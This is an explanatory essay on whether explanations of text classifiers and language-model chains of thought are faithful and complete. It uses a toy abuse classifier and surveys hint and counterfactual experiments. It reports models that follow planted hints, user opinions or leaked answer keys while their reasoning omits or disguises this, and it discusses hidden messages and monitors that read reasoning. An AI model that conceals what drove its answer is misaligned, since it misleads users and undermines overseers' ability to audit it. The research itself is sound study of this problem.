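# Faithfulness and completeness in explanations of text classification

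## What faithful and complete mean for an explanation of a text classifier

Text classification means assigning a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Examples include filtering spam from email, moderating comments, and labeling the sentiment of film reviews. The classifier is the program that picks the label. It can be as small as a list of word weights or as large as a language model instructed to answer "abusive" or "not abusive". A feature is anything in the input that can affect the decision, such as a word, a phrase, a stated fact, or a writing style.

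An explanation gives a person an account of why the classifier chose its label. People want one partly because a classifier can be accurate for bad reasons. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, retells a well-known medical case. Neural networks beat older methods at predicting which pneumonia patients were in danger, but in the training records, asthma was associated with a lower risk of death. Asthmatic patients were actually at higher risk, and they died less often because hospitals treated them faster. An explanation that listed a patient's age and blood pressure but left out the asthma could be entirely true and still hide what a doctor most needed to know. Researchers disagree about whether such an explanation is unfaithful or merely incomplete, partly because they define the two words differently.

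### A classifier small enough to check

With a large model nobody can simply look up the basis of a decision, so an invented case is useful. Take a classifier that detects abuse in online comments from four words. Every comment starts with a score of −1. The classifier adds 3 if the comment contains "idiot", 3 for "moron", 0.8 for "silly" and 0.5 for "immigrant". Each word counts once, however often it occurs, and nothing else in the comment has any effect. A logistic function turns the score $s$ into a probability,

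$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

and the label is "abusive" when $p$ is above 0.5, which happens exactly when the score is above zero.

| Comment | Score | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "As an immigrant I say only an idiot and a moron would believe this" | 5.5 | 0.996 | abusive |
| B: "As an immigrant I find this silly" | 0.3 | 0.574 | abusive |
| B without the word "immigrant" | −0.2 | 0.450 | not abusive |

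The weight on "immigrant" is a defect, since the word is not an insult. A classifier could learn such a weight from training comments in which abuse and talk of immigration often appeared together. The weight decides the label of comment B but hardly affects comment A, where the score without it is 5.0 and the probability is 0.993.

### Highlights, written reasons and their order

Explanations of text classifiers mostly take one of two forms. A highlight, which many papers call an extractive rationale, is a selection of words or sentences from the input. For comment A, it might be "idiot" and "moron". A free-text explanation gives reasons in ordinary sentences. Camburu's example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "A person is in the park" follows from "A woman is walking her dog in the park" because a woman is a person, and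 walking in the park implies being there. A highlight couldn't convey this, since the input doesn't state that a woman is a person. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) studies free text because it can bring in background knowledge that the model used. Highlights are narrower, which makes them much easier to measure.

A language model can write its reasons before or after the label. It produces text piece by piece, computing each piece from everything that came before. In the explain-then-predict order, the reasons come first, so the model computes the label partly from them. Chain of thought, the best-known chain-style explanation, uses this order, with the model writing out intermediate steps before its answer. In the predict-then-explain order, the model has already produced the label when it starts writing reasons for it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact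 of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) traces both names to a 2018 paper by Camburu and others.

Methods for producing highlights divide in a similar way. Some systems select a few words and pass only those to the part that predicts the label. Other methods explain a finished classifier from the outside. One of them, LIME, blanks out different combinations of words in the text, runs the classifier on the altered copies, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The weights of that model are the explanation.

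### Faithfulness against plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. Their example of the danger is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual basis. If that explanation is convincing but false, it may be the worst kind the judge could receive.

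The distinction rules out some obvious ways of testing explanations. Reader ratings measure only plausibility, because readers do not know how the model works. Comparing an explanation with the reasons human annotators give for the correct answer also fails, because those reasons reflect what a model should do rather than what it does. No annotator would mark "immigrant" as a sign of abuse in comment B, so the comparison would count against the one explanation that exposes the model's fault.

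Even a measurable benefit to users does little to show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, trust the model more when it is right, and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show how the model made its decision.

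So what would it take to reflect a process? Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition in the literature. They found three working assumptions behind the tests that people were using:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Explanations should therefore not jump about between near-identical inputs.
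- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. This is what allows a highlight to count as faithful at all.

They leave open whether any of these is true. The abuse classifier's score satisfies the independence assumption exactly, since each word adds its weight regardless of the other words. But the classifier casts doubt on the assumption that equal predictions imply equal reasoning. A rule that labels a comment abusive if it contains "idiot", or "moron", or both "silly" and "immigrant" uses no arithmetic, yet it gives the same label as the weighted sum on every possible comment. On comment A, a program that checks these conditions in order stops at "idiot" and never checks for "immigrant", while the weighted sum includes the weight of "immigrant". The true accounts of the two programs therefore differ, and a test built on the assumption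 would treat that difference as unfaithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other main proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates a process and so loses information, which means it will fail to match the process on some inputs. A long enough search will find such an input, so every method fails a yes-or-no standard, and researchers learn very little from showing another failure. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to be able to call a method faithful enough for some use. The degree might vary by model and task (a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering), or by region of the input space, down to a single input.

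This seems right for large models, since an exact account of billions of weights would be of no use to a reader. But an approximation can get something wrong or leave something out, and a single scale of faithfulness does not distinguish between the two.

### Describing a decision and causing it

When a model writes its reasons before giving a label, the reasons can influence the label. Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore separate two properties that researchers had been studying under one name. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the degree that it describes the basis of the decision. Causal faithfulness also requires that the label depend on the text of the explanation. Researchers test this by editing or deleting some of the written steps and checking whether the label changes.

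Text that comes after the label cannot meet the causal condition, however accurate it is. If "idiot +3, moron +3, immigrant +0.5" is printed underneath the label of comment A, it is an exact description but has no influence on the label. Text can also influence the label but leave out part of what led to it. Suppose a language model writes "This comment is insulting" and then answers "abusive", and the answer flips when a researcher changes the sentence to "This comment is polite". The label depends on the text, but the mention of an immigrant may have led the model to write "insulting", and the text does not show this.

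Siegel and colleagues have two further reasons for measuring the properties separately. First, it may be hard to make a model depend on its written steps, because a capable model can solve many tasks without them. Earlier experiments by Lanham and others had found that chain of thought improved accuracy only slightly outside mathematics. Second, a model might come to use words differently from people, either because meanings drift gradually or because training pressure leads it to hide messages in the text. The label would then depend on text whose plain meaning is misleading. Tests of whether an explanation mentions some feature concern explanatory faithfulness.

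### Two senses of completeness

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from logic to study explanations of a music recommender. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). A designer can vary the two independently.

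*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) applies the concepts of soundness and completeness to a text classifier that sorts messages into folders. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree reduces soundness, because the explanation describes a different model. Explaining a model with 10,000 features by only the ten most discriminative ones reduces completeness, even if the model does use all ten.

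For a single decision, completeness in this sense is the degree to which the explanation covers the features that the model relied on. Later work on text classifiers often treats it as part of faithfulness. Two common scores for highlights are sufficiency, how much the model's confidence falls when it is given only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness, how much it falls when those words are removed. A survey, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), lists both as measures of faithfulness and describes comprehensiveness as including all the features necessary for the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the two as the components of faithfulness. On that usage, an explanation that omits a necessary feature is by definition unfaithful to that extent.

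Other papers treat faithfulness and completeness as related but distinct. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets by Sarah Wiegreffe and Ana Marasović, holds that a highlight can be valid without being comprehensive, and that comprehensiveness is a way to measure faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that when an explanation omits a hint that researchers planted in the input, some of the apparent unfaithfulness may be incompleteness.

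"Complete" can also mean that an explanation includes all the evidence in the text that a careful reader would cite in support of the label. This sense concerns the text, not the model, and a writer can easily switch to it by accident. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis, describes a system that selects sentences as its explanation. The selection is complete if the remaining sentences seldom lead the model to its original prediction, and the thesis takes this to mean that the selection has missed no sentence indicating the correct label. It thus uses a test of the model's behavior to draw a conclusion about the evidence in the text. The two kinds of completeness are nearly equivalent when the model reads much as a person does.

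For the abuse classifier, faithfulness and completeness of evidence conflict. Suppose comment A ended "would believe this, you vermin". "Vermin" is strong evidence of abuse, arguably the strongest in the comment, but the classifier has no weight for it, so the score stays at 5.5. An explanation that gives "vermin" as a reason for the label covers the evidence more completely but is less faithful, because the classifier did not use the word. The opposite happens with "immigrant", which a faithful explanation has to include because the classifier uses it, even though it does not belong in a list of the evidence.

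Camburu makes much the same distinction, using "correctness" to mean a sound argument for the right answer, regardless of how the model reached it. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses transparent linear classifiers, similar to the invented one, to extract reference evidence from texts, and compares language models' explanations with that evidence. Because the linear classifier is a separate model from the one that wrote the explanation, agreement shows that the explanation cites evidence present in the text, but does not show whether the language model used it.

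"Completeness" has other meanings too. In attribution methods, which give each feature a numerical share of the output, it means that the shares add up to the output, usually minus the output for an empty baseline input. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) uses the word for how well an explanation generalises to other cases.

Camburu shows that even a trivial program can have two correct lists of the features it relied on, so there may be no single list for an explanation to cover. The program rates a review's sentiment as 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7, and "nice" alone triggers that result. Without "nice", the rating would fall only to 0.6, because the text still contains "good". Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution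 over all combinations of the other features, therefore give "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3. Camburu accepts both answers, "nice" alone and the two words together, as true explanations. The abuse classifier avoids this problem for its score, because the features it used in a comment are the weighted words that occur there.

### Four explanations of comment A

In comment A those words are "idiot", "moron" and "immigrant". Because we know the weights, we can write explanations that have either property without the other.

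| Explanation | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| "Idiot" and "moron" each raised the score by 3, and "immigrant" raised it by 0.5. | yes | yes |
| "Idiot" and "moron" each raised the score by 3. | yes | no |
| "Idiot" and "moron" raised the score, and "immigrant" lowered it. | no | yes |
| "Would believe this" raised the score, because the phrase expresses contempt. | no | no |

A reader can recompute the score of 5.5 from the starting value of −1 and the explanation that lists all three weights. The explanation that reverses the effect of "immigrant" mentions the same three words, so it would pass a check for missing words, but a reader would wrongly think that the classifier had counted the writer's background in the writer's favour. The explanation about contempt mentions nothing that the classifier used. It is still a reasonable observation about the comment, and a moderator who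 had never seen the weights might well find it the most perceptive of the four.

The explanation that names just the two insults is marked "yes" for faithfulness because both of its claims are true and it isn't presented as exhaustive. If it were reworded as "Only 'idiot' and 'moron' raised the score", it would be false, even though it would name the same features.

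## The case that omitting a decisive feature makes an explanation unfaithful

Comment B, "As an immigrant I find this silly", is a stronger case against omitting features than comment A. Suppose a moderator asks why the classifier labeled it abusive and gets the answer "it calls the post silly". The answer is true, since "silly" added 0.8 to the score, but without "immigrant" the label would have been "not abusive". The moderator will probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier treats "I find this silly" as abuse whoever writes it, and will have no reason to suspect that it penalizes people for saying they are immigrants.

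The argument for calling this explanation unfaithful is that it gives readers a false belief about why the classifier gave the label, even if every statement in it is true. A feature is decisive if changing it alone would change the label, which makes it part of the reason for that label. Someone who asks why a comment was labeled "abusive" wants to know why it got that label instead of the other one, and assumes the stated reasons are the ones that made the difference. If the explanation omits a decisive feature, they will wrongly conclude that the feature made no difference.

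Under this standard, an explanation can omit features that aren't decisive. In comment A, "immigrant" makes no difference to the label, so an explanation that names only "idiot" and "moron" omits nothing decisive.

### The counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) turned this argument into an experiment in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They start from a finding in cognitive science that people who want an event explained usually look for what made it happen instead of something else. They create such a factor by inserting words into an input until the model's label changes, then check whether the explanation of the new label mentions those words.

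The abuse classifier shows how this works. "I find this silly" gets the label "not abusive", and putting "As an immigrant" in front of it changes the label. If the explanation of the new label is "it calls the post silly", it fails. In general, let $f(x)$ be the label for input $x$, let $x'$ be the same input with a set of words $W$ inserted, and let $e'$ be the explanation given for $x'$. Then

$$\text{if } f(x') \neq f(x) \text{ and } W \cap e' = \varnothing, \text{ then } e' \text{ is unfaithful.}$$

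A single word from $W$ is enough for a pass.

Atanasova and colleagues used three datasets that include human-written explanations: e-SNLI, which covers natural language inference; CoS-E, which has commonsense questions with three possible answers; and ComVE, which has pairs of sentences, one of which defies common sense. They trained T5-base, a small language model, to produce labels and explanations in four setups. The setups differed in whether one model produced both or separate models produced each, and in whether the explanation was written for a particular label.

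They inserted words in two ways. The simple way was to try four random adjectives or adverbs at each of four places in the text. The other way used a second T5 model as an editor. They trained it to fill in one to three consecutive words hidden from a text, given the label the classifier had assigned, so that it learned which words go with which label. They then gave it a label the classifier had not chosen and used it to generate four insertions at each of four places.

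One e-SNLI input describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, followed by the statement "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the editor changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is sensible because the suit is black. But its explanation was that a man is not a tall person.

The results below combine both kinds of insertion and give the range over the four setups.

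| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the label | Share of those with an explanation that omits the insertion | Failures as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

No setup was consistently better than the others. Exact word matching could have missed paraphrases, so one of the researchers read 800 explanations by hand and found none. An input counts as a failure if any of up to 32 insertions exposes an unfaithful explanation, and Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more insertions could raise the percentages. They therefore measure how often a deliberate search can find a failure, which is different from how often the model's explanations omit something decisive in ordinary use.

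A second test in the same paper detects some omissions. If the stated reasons were enough to produce the label, a new input built only from those reasons should get the same label. The explanation "It calls the post silly" also fails this test, because the classifier does not label "I find this silly" on its own as abusive. Atanasova and colleagues found such failures on 23 to 40 percent of ComVE inputs. On e-SNLI, where they could rebuild fewer than half the inputs, the figure was 8 to 10 percent.

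They acknowledge limits to what the counterfactual test can prove. Some insertions are close to nonsense ("a semi-formal drummer"), and an insertion might change the label indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to other words. They suspect that this is rare and think the explanation should mention the insertion anyway. A model could also pass every time and still write unfaithful explanations, because the test covers only the inserted words that the search happens to find. Copying the whole input into the explanation would pass too. They accept that an explanation that fails the test may still be faithful to other factors behind the prediction.

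*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) states no such reservation. It uses the same test, with a GPT model choosing the adjectives and adverbs to insert. It calls an explanation that omits the insertion unfaithful because it "fails to reflect the factor that actually changed the model's prediction", and treats a lower failure rate as higher faithfulness in general.

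### The hint test

For models that write a chain of thought before answering, researchers mostly use a different version of the experiment. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a cue that points to one of the options, and look at the cases where the model switches to that option. They then measure the share of those cases in which the written reasoning mentions the cue.

The idea that omitting a decisive feature makes an explanation unfaithful goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). In one of their manipulations, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on a new question where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations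 gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, DeepLearning.AI's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it seemed to have relied on the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

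Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reused them, with more explicit wording, on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He ran 498 questions from the same two sources with and without hints, 41,832 runs in all. In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the hinted option, which was always wrong.

| Hint | Form in Chen and colleagues' experiment | Mention rate found by Young |
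|---|---|---|
| Consistency | An earlier turn of the conversation in which the model appears to have given the answer already | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | The user says which answer they think is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question that list the answer | 69.9% |
| Leaked grader | A piece of checking code that accepts only one answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | A message that the model has broken into the system, along with the answer | 79.4% |
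| Visual pattern | A black square next to the right option in ten worked examples, and next to the hinted option in the real question | left out of the comparison, with only 186 switches |

The average across the 12 models was 69.7 percent, far above the 2025 figures. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash was lowest at 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was highest at 89.9 percent. Model size explained almost none of the difference. The models were worst at admitting that they had deferred to an expert or to their own earlier answer, and were fairly open about using a stolen answer key. Young had expected them to be worst at admitting the subtle hints.

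Much of the apparent improvement since 2025 may come from differences in how faithfulness is measured. For DeepSeek-R1, Young reports 74.8 percent, Chen and colleagues report 39 percent, and a third study, cited by Barez and colleagues, reports 59 percent. Young's explicit hints may be easier for a model to notice and mention. The choice of judge also matters, because another language model usually decides whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In a replication, the safety organization Redwood Research gave the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts to two judges. Claude Opus 4.8 rated them much more faithful than the 2025 study had, while the older Claude 3 Opus came close to the original number. Without known correct answers, there is no way to tell which judge is right.

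The measured rate also depends on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young scored the same cases with a procedure that checks for telltale phrases first and uses judges only when it finds none. For the sycophancy hint, which quoted a Stanford professor, that procedure gave a rate of 97.3 percent. The stricter judge, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, gave 53.9 percent. A chain can mention the professor's view and then give other grounds for the same answer at length, without showing that the view was decisive. If omission is a fault because it leaves the reader with a false belief, such a chain has much the same fault.

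Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, use the stricter standard in their measure. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested topics along with evidence of the user's leanings, such as a profile or a series of emails. They counted how often an answer that matched those leanings came with a stated decision to tailor it. Merely mentioning the user's view did not count. For every model, such statements were less frequent when a software tool returned the evidence than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. They were also less frequent when the models had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it.

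Reasoning models write a working trace and then an answer for the user, and either could count as the explanation. Using a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero, so someone who read only that model's answers would not learn about the hint.

Redwood Research ran the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, and all of them followed some wrong hints. Anthropic's model documentation had said that recent Claude models hardly follow such hints any more, which would have left the test with nothing to measure. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint and rarely admitted it. These results need some care, because the newest closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, and the summarizer could have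 left out an admission. An automated research system also did much of the experimental work, and the post's author is about 85 percent confident in the basic conclusions.

All 30 models disclosed using a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from questions the model would have answered correctly on a second try without any hint. When Redwood Research removed questions that a model got right at least once in five attempts without a hint, the gap shrank to 19 points.

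Models do not always omit the decisive feature. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) studies eleven models given hints that they have to decode, for instance by multiplying large numbers or solving a small puzzle. Some of the models could decode the hints without writing anything down, but they still tended to write out their use of them. The paper conjectures that training has entrenched this habit, and warns that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

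### Valid reasoning that leaves out the deciding fact

In many of these failures, the explanation is wrong as well as incomplete. The T5 model's explanation was false, because a man can be a tall person. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint that the answer is 4, and the model made up arithmetic to arrive at 4. These errors are enough to fault the explanations, regardless of what they omit. To isolate omission, we need a case where the written reasoning is valid and leads to the right answer, but leaves out what changed the model's output.

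Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie (2026), in *Correct but Incomplete*, looked for this kind of omission. They gave six open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters each a set of science questions, arithmetic problems and yes-or-no factual questions. They then repeated the questions with a "key fact" added, the correct answer presented as the user's guess. Accuracy rose by roughly 2.5 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. For each model they took 30 cases in which a wrong answer had become right, and one author read the reasoning in all 180.

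The reasoning left out the user's guess in 173 of the 180 cases, and in 90 to 100 percent of the cases for each model. About half of those 173 chains were logically valid, so a reader checking one of the valid chains line by line would find nothing wrong with it. The valid share ranged from 37 percent for OLMo to 59 percent for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

Richards and colleagues argue that such chains cannot support an audit, comparing them to worked solutions in a school exam. An examiner who reads a few solutions can conclude that the student is able to solve problems of that kind only if the student used the written steps to get the answers. If the student copied an answer and then wrote out a valid derivation, the examiner can't use the derivation to predict how the student will do on the next problem. An auditor of a language model has the same problem, made worse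 because nothing in a valid chain shows whether the model copied. Richards and colleagues would rather audit systems that work through recorded actions, such as searches and calculations, since the record at least shows steps that the system carried out.

The comparison is convincing, but the experiment does not establish that all 173 chains were like the copied exam. It only compares prompts with the guess to prompts without it. Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer when that answer is unstable, and Redwood Research's resampling shows how often models correctly answer questions they previously got wrong. In some of these cases, the model may have solved the problem by the steps it wrote, and the guess may only have disrupted the earlier error. A control with an irrelevant or wrong guess would have helped to distinguish these cases from copying. The concern is greatest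 for arithmetic, where adding the guess raised Qwen's accuracy only from 89.5 to 92 percent, and weakest for the yes-or-no questions, where Mistral's rose from 17 to 75 percent.

Richards and colleagues say they have shown only that correct but incomplete chains of thought exist, and that no current method can measure how common they are on ordinary questions. But in their conclusion they call chains of thought "structurally post-hoc", meaning that the model always arrives at its answer first and justifies it afterwards. They tested only six small models with one kind of hint, which isn't enough to support a claim about all chains of thought.

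### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues make the most general version of the case. They set three requirements for a faithful chain of thought: its steps must be sound, the conclusion must depend on them, and together they must disclose all the relevant causes of the conclusion. Unmentioned hints violate the third requirement, but the paper also gives other kinds of evidence. One model miscalculated the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, as children learn to do. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had combined an addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size.

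Barez and colleagues also offer a reason to expect such mismatches. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes many things in parallel and often has several routes to the same answer. For example, a model working out the square root of 144 still answers 12 when the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its working. A chain of thought is a series of sentences, so it can follow at most one of those routes. They conclude that a chain of thought is useful for communication but doesn't by itself explain a decision, and that anyone who treats it as an explanation should first verify it by other means, such as editing the steps or intervening on the model's internal activity. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treat it as a way of interpreting models. In medicine, 16 of 42 papers did so.

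In the hypotenuse and addition examples, the text misdescribes the computation, so they count against the chain whether or not omission makes an explanation unfaithful. The point about parallel routes does concern omission, but it sets too strict a standard. If a faithful text must report every route, no text in ordinary language can be faithful, and we can't use the standard to distinguish an explanation that includes "I chose B because the professor did" from one that hides this reason.

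Barez and colleagues seem to see the difficulty. Right after requiring a chain to disclose all relevant causes, they add that they don't read this too stringently, and that an incomplete chain can still give enough insight for a particular task. Later in the paper, they return to the strict reading and write that faithfulness requires all relevant internal steps to appear accurately in the text. Their practical advice depends only on the lenient reading, because users have reason enough to check a chain by other means if they can't tell from its text whether something decisive is missing.

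### One decisive feature or every feature

The experiments support requiring an explanation to mention a decisive feature, but not requiring it to mention every feature. In each experiment, researchers plant one feature, observe that the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that feature. If it doesn't, the explanation has left out something that mattered. Because the test checks for only one feature, an explanation that passes may still omit others.

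Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, applies a stricter standard, under which an explanation should mention a hint even if the hint had no effect. He reports that 11 models mentioned a hint in only 20.7 percent of trials, but this includes trials in which the hint made no difference. In one of these, a tag claimed that GDP stands for "General Development Plan". Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the tag, gave the right answer, and explained what GDP means. Mehta counts the hint as unreported, but the tag was not part of the reason for the answer, so the explanation left out no decisive feature. Telling models to report everything can also produce false reports. When told to look for hints and state what they found, the models reported hints in 68.2 percent of the questions that contained none. Both figures are rough because, as Mehta acknowledges, he relied on unvalidated keyword matching.

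Even the narrower demand does not define faithfulness, because it can rule out an explanation without specifying what a good one should contain. Removing either "idiot" or "moron" alone from comment A gives a score of 2.5 and leaves the label unchanged, so neither word is decisive on its own. A rule that requires only decisive features would therefore let an explanation of comment A leave out both insults.

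When researchers plant a feature, they know exactly what they changed. By contrast, the word "immigrant" was already in comment B, and in a large model no list of weights shows that it mattered. But planted cues are unusual in a question, and a model may treat a leaked answer key differently from a word that belongs in the text. Whether models leave out naturally occurring features therefore needs separate evidence.

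The claim about readers has the weakest support. The counterfactual and hint tests check the text by word matching or with a judge model, and Richards and colleagues relied on a member of their own team. None of these checks involved asking ordinary readers what they took an explanation to rule out. It is plausible that people read "because it calls the post silly" as naming everything that made the difference, but that depends on the wording. If the moderator had read "among other things, it calls the post silly", they would be much less likely to form the false belief, but the explanation would still fail the counterfactual test.

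## The case that an explanation can be faithful and incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful. Their argument starts from the parallel computation that Barez and colleagues describe. Writing that computation as a single sequence of sentences compresses it and loses detail, so a missing hint shows only that the chain is incomplete. To show that the chain is unfaithful, a critic would have to find something in it that misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues concluded that a chain is not an explanation by itself, whereas Zaman and Srivastava conclude that nobody should have expected it to list every cause.

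One of their examples comes from a school science test. Scientists have found large areas of fossilized wood in an Arizona desert, and the question is what the ancient environment was. A model answered "desert". When the prompt began with a remark that a Stanford professor favored "forest", the model wrote that fossilized wood is evidence of trees, which are scarce in deserts and plentiful in forests, and it answered "forest". The chain of thought never mentions the professor, so it fails the hint test. But each step is true, the conclusion follows, and the answer is right.

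Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful. They accept the hint test as a narrower measure of whether a model reports an intervention that the researchers know about. They also object that the test prioritizes one factor over all others, which in their view makes it a test of plausibility. This objection is weaker than the one about compression. The test only counts cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option, so the hint's importance doesn't depend on what the researchers find plausible.

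### What people leave out

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist sees no reason to hold language models' explanations to a higher standard than people's. A hard decision can depend on more factors than anyone could write down, and the person deciding is not aware of all of them. We know this when we listen to people explain themselves, and we don't usually call them liars for leaving factors out.

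nostalgebraist also objects to a definition behind many experiments, on which a chain is faithful if the answer depends on the text of the chain and nothing else. A chain can be accurate without meeting that condition. On an easy question, the model may know the answer at once, and the chain and the answer are then two reports of the same knowledge. A chain can also meet the condition and be misleading, as with the hidden messages that Siegel and colleagues worried about. To show how odd the condition is, the essay imagines a machine that takes over a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine then lets go just before they name the language of Paris. "French" is the honest way to finish, but the experimenter would record it as unfaithful.

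Research on people supports the premise that explanations are selective. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and instead pick one or two causes. For example, psychologists have run experiments with a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. The story contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the death, but people cite only a handful.

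However, people select causes systematically. According to Miller, they mainly cite what differs from some alternative, which is the finding behind the counterfactual test. They also favor abnormal conditions over normal ones. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they mention the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch. A hint that flips an answer meets both criteria, because it is the only difference between the two prompts and science questions do not normally mention professors. Miller's findings therefore justify omitting background conditions such as the oxygen, but not causes such as the seals or the hint.

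A defender can partly answer this objection, because the reader may have another contrast in mind. Someone who wonders why the answer is "forest" and not "desert" wants to know what distinguishes the two, and the presence of trees does. The professor matters only to someone comparing two runs of the model, and a user sees just one.

### How a hint can tilt a chain without appearing in it

If the hint is not one of the steps, it must still affect the answer somehow. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) propose that it nudges the reasoning. While writing a chain of thought, a model makes many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present it, and whether to go back and check. A hint can shift each choice slightly toward the hinted answer.

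They tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, using MMLU exam questions with a hint that a professor favored a wrong answer. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. For 40 questions, the hint raised the frequency of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these, they hand-picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the first sentence of that chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

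The more of the chain Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though it had never seen the hint. The rate usually climbed gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. The word "Wait", which these models tend to start corrections with, appeared 30 percent less often in chains written with a hint. They conclude that such a chain is real but biased reasoning, and that a reader looking for one false sentence may not find any.

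Their second experiment is closer to text classification. Qwen3-8B read a job description and a résumé and answered yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. Only the name on the résumé changed, to suggest a Black or White woman or man. In eight cases where the model's answers varied, Macar and colleagues grouped the sentences in its chains of thought by meaning and measured how each group shifted the decision. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified, for example, pushed strongly toward "no". Differences in which kinds of sentence appeared accounted, on average, for 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. That figure comes from a regression, which was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The regression can't rule out that an early leaning produced both the sentences and the decision.

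Nudging explains how a chain of thought can affect a decision and still omit the hint. Suppose a model is more likely to write "overqualified" about a candidate with one name than about a candidate with another, and it rejects the first candidate for that reason. The stated reason is true of the résumé and did affect the decision. But the model raised it for this candidate and not the other because of the name, and nobody could learn this from the chain. Whether the chain is faithful then depends on whether it has to explain only the decision or also the choice of reasons.

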